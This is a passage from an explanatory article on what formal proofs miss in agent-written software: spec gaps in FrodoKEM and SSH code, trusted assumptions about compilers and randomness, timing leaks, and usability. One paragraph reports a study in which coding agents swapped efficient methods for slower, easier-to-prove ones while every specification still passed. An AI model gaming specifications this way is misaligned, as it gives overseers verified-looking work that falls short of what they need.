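Philipp reports two faults in code for which GNATprove had proved every obligation. The first was in the agent's implementation of FrodoKEM, which has several security settings. The code packed two bits of a message into each number, which is correct only for the smallest setting. It passed the official tests for that setting but failed those for the larger ones.

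The second mistake was in SSH, a protocol for secure connections between computers. Both ends of a connection calculate the same secret keys by combining several values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of the values. When the software connected to OpenSSH, a widely used independent program, the opening exchange still worked because it didn't depend on those keys, but the first encrypted message failed. If the agent's software had connected only to another copy of itself, both copies would have made the same mistake and the connection would have worked.

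In both cases the proof was valid, but nobody had specified the property that failed. Official test values and a program by other developers, both from outside the project, caught the faults.

#### Hardware and libraries

A proof about source code also depends on everything the code uses. Philipp's software gets its random numbers from Linux, and GNATprove assumes they are suitable. If they were predictable, an attacker could guess the keys even though the encryption code was correct. The proof also does not cover errors the compiler might introduce.

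CompCert's proof addresses the compiler problem only for the central part of compilation. The theorem does not cover the steps that read the source text or those that turn the final assembly code into a working program. Lean's own compiler, which is unproved, must also translate the Lean version of CompCert before it can run.

The sorting program's proof also depends on assumptions. It covers lists of any length, but a real computer can run out of memory. It also requires that for any two values, one is less than or equal to the other, which fails for "not a number", a special value that a program may store after dividing zero by zero. Engineers can write down each assumption and assign a check to it, such as a limit on the list's length or a test on the actual hardware. Aircraft software still needs tests of the compiled program.

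#### Properties that are hard to state

A specification of inputs and outputs leaves out some requirements. Encryption code can give correct results but take slightly longer for some secret keys than for others, which lets an attacker work out the key by timing the code. Philipp therefore added two timing tests that the agent's code had to pass. These tests are weaker than a proof, but they gave the agent a definite goal.

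Software can also become slower when nobody specifies its speed. In five cases that Ye and colleagues examined, an agent replaced a complicated method with a simpler one that was easier to prove correct but less efficient, and all the specifications still held. In an aircraft, a correct answer that arrives too late can be as dangerous as a wrong one, so the time limit has to be a requirement with its own tests.

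Other properties need human judgement. Philipp's project included a messaging program, and no proof could show whether its screens were pleasant to use. For the landing-gear warning, a team could specify that the sound starts within half a second and prove or test that it does. But they would need to test with pilots in a simulator to learn whether a tired crew would notice the sound and understand it.
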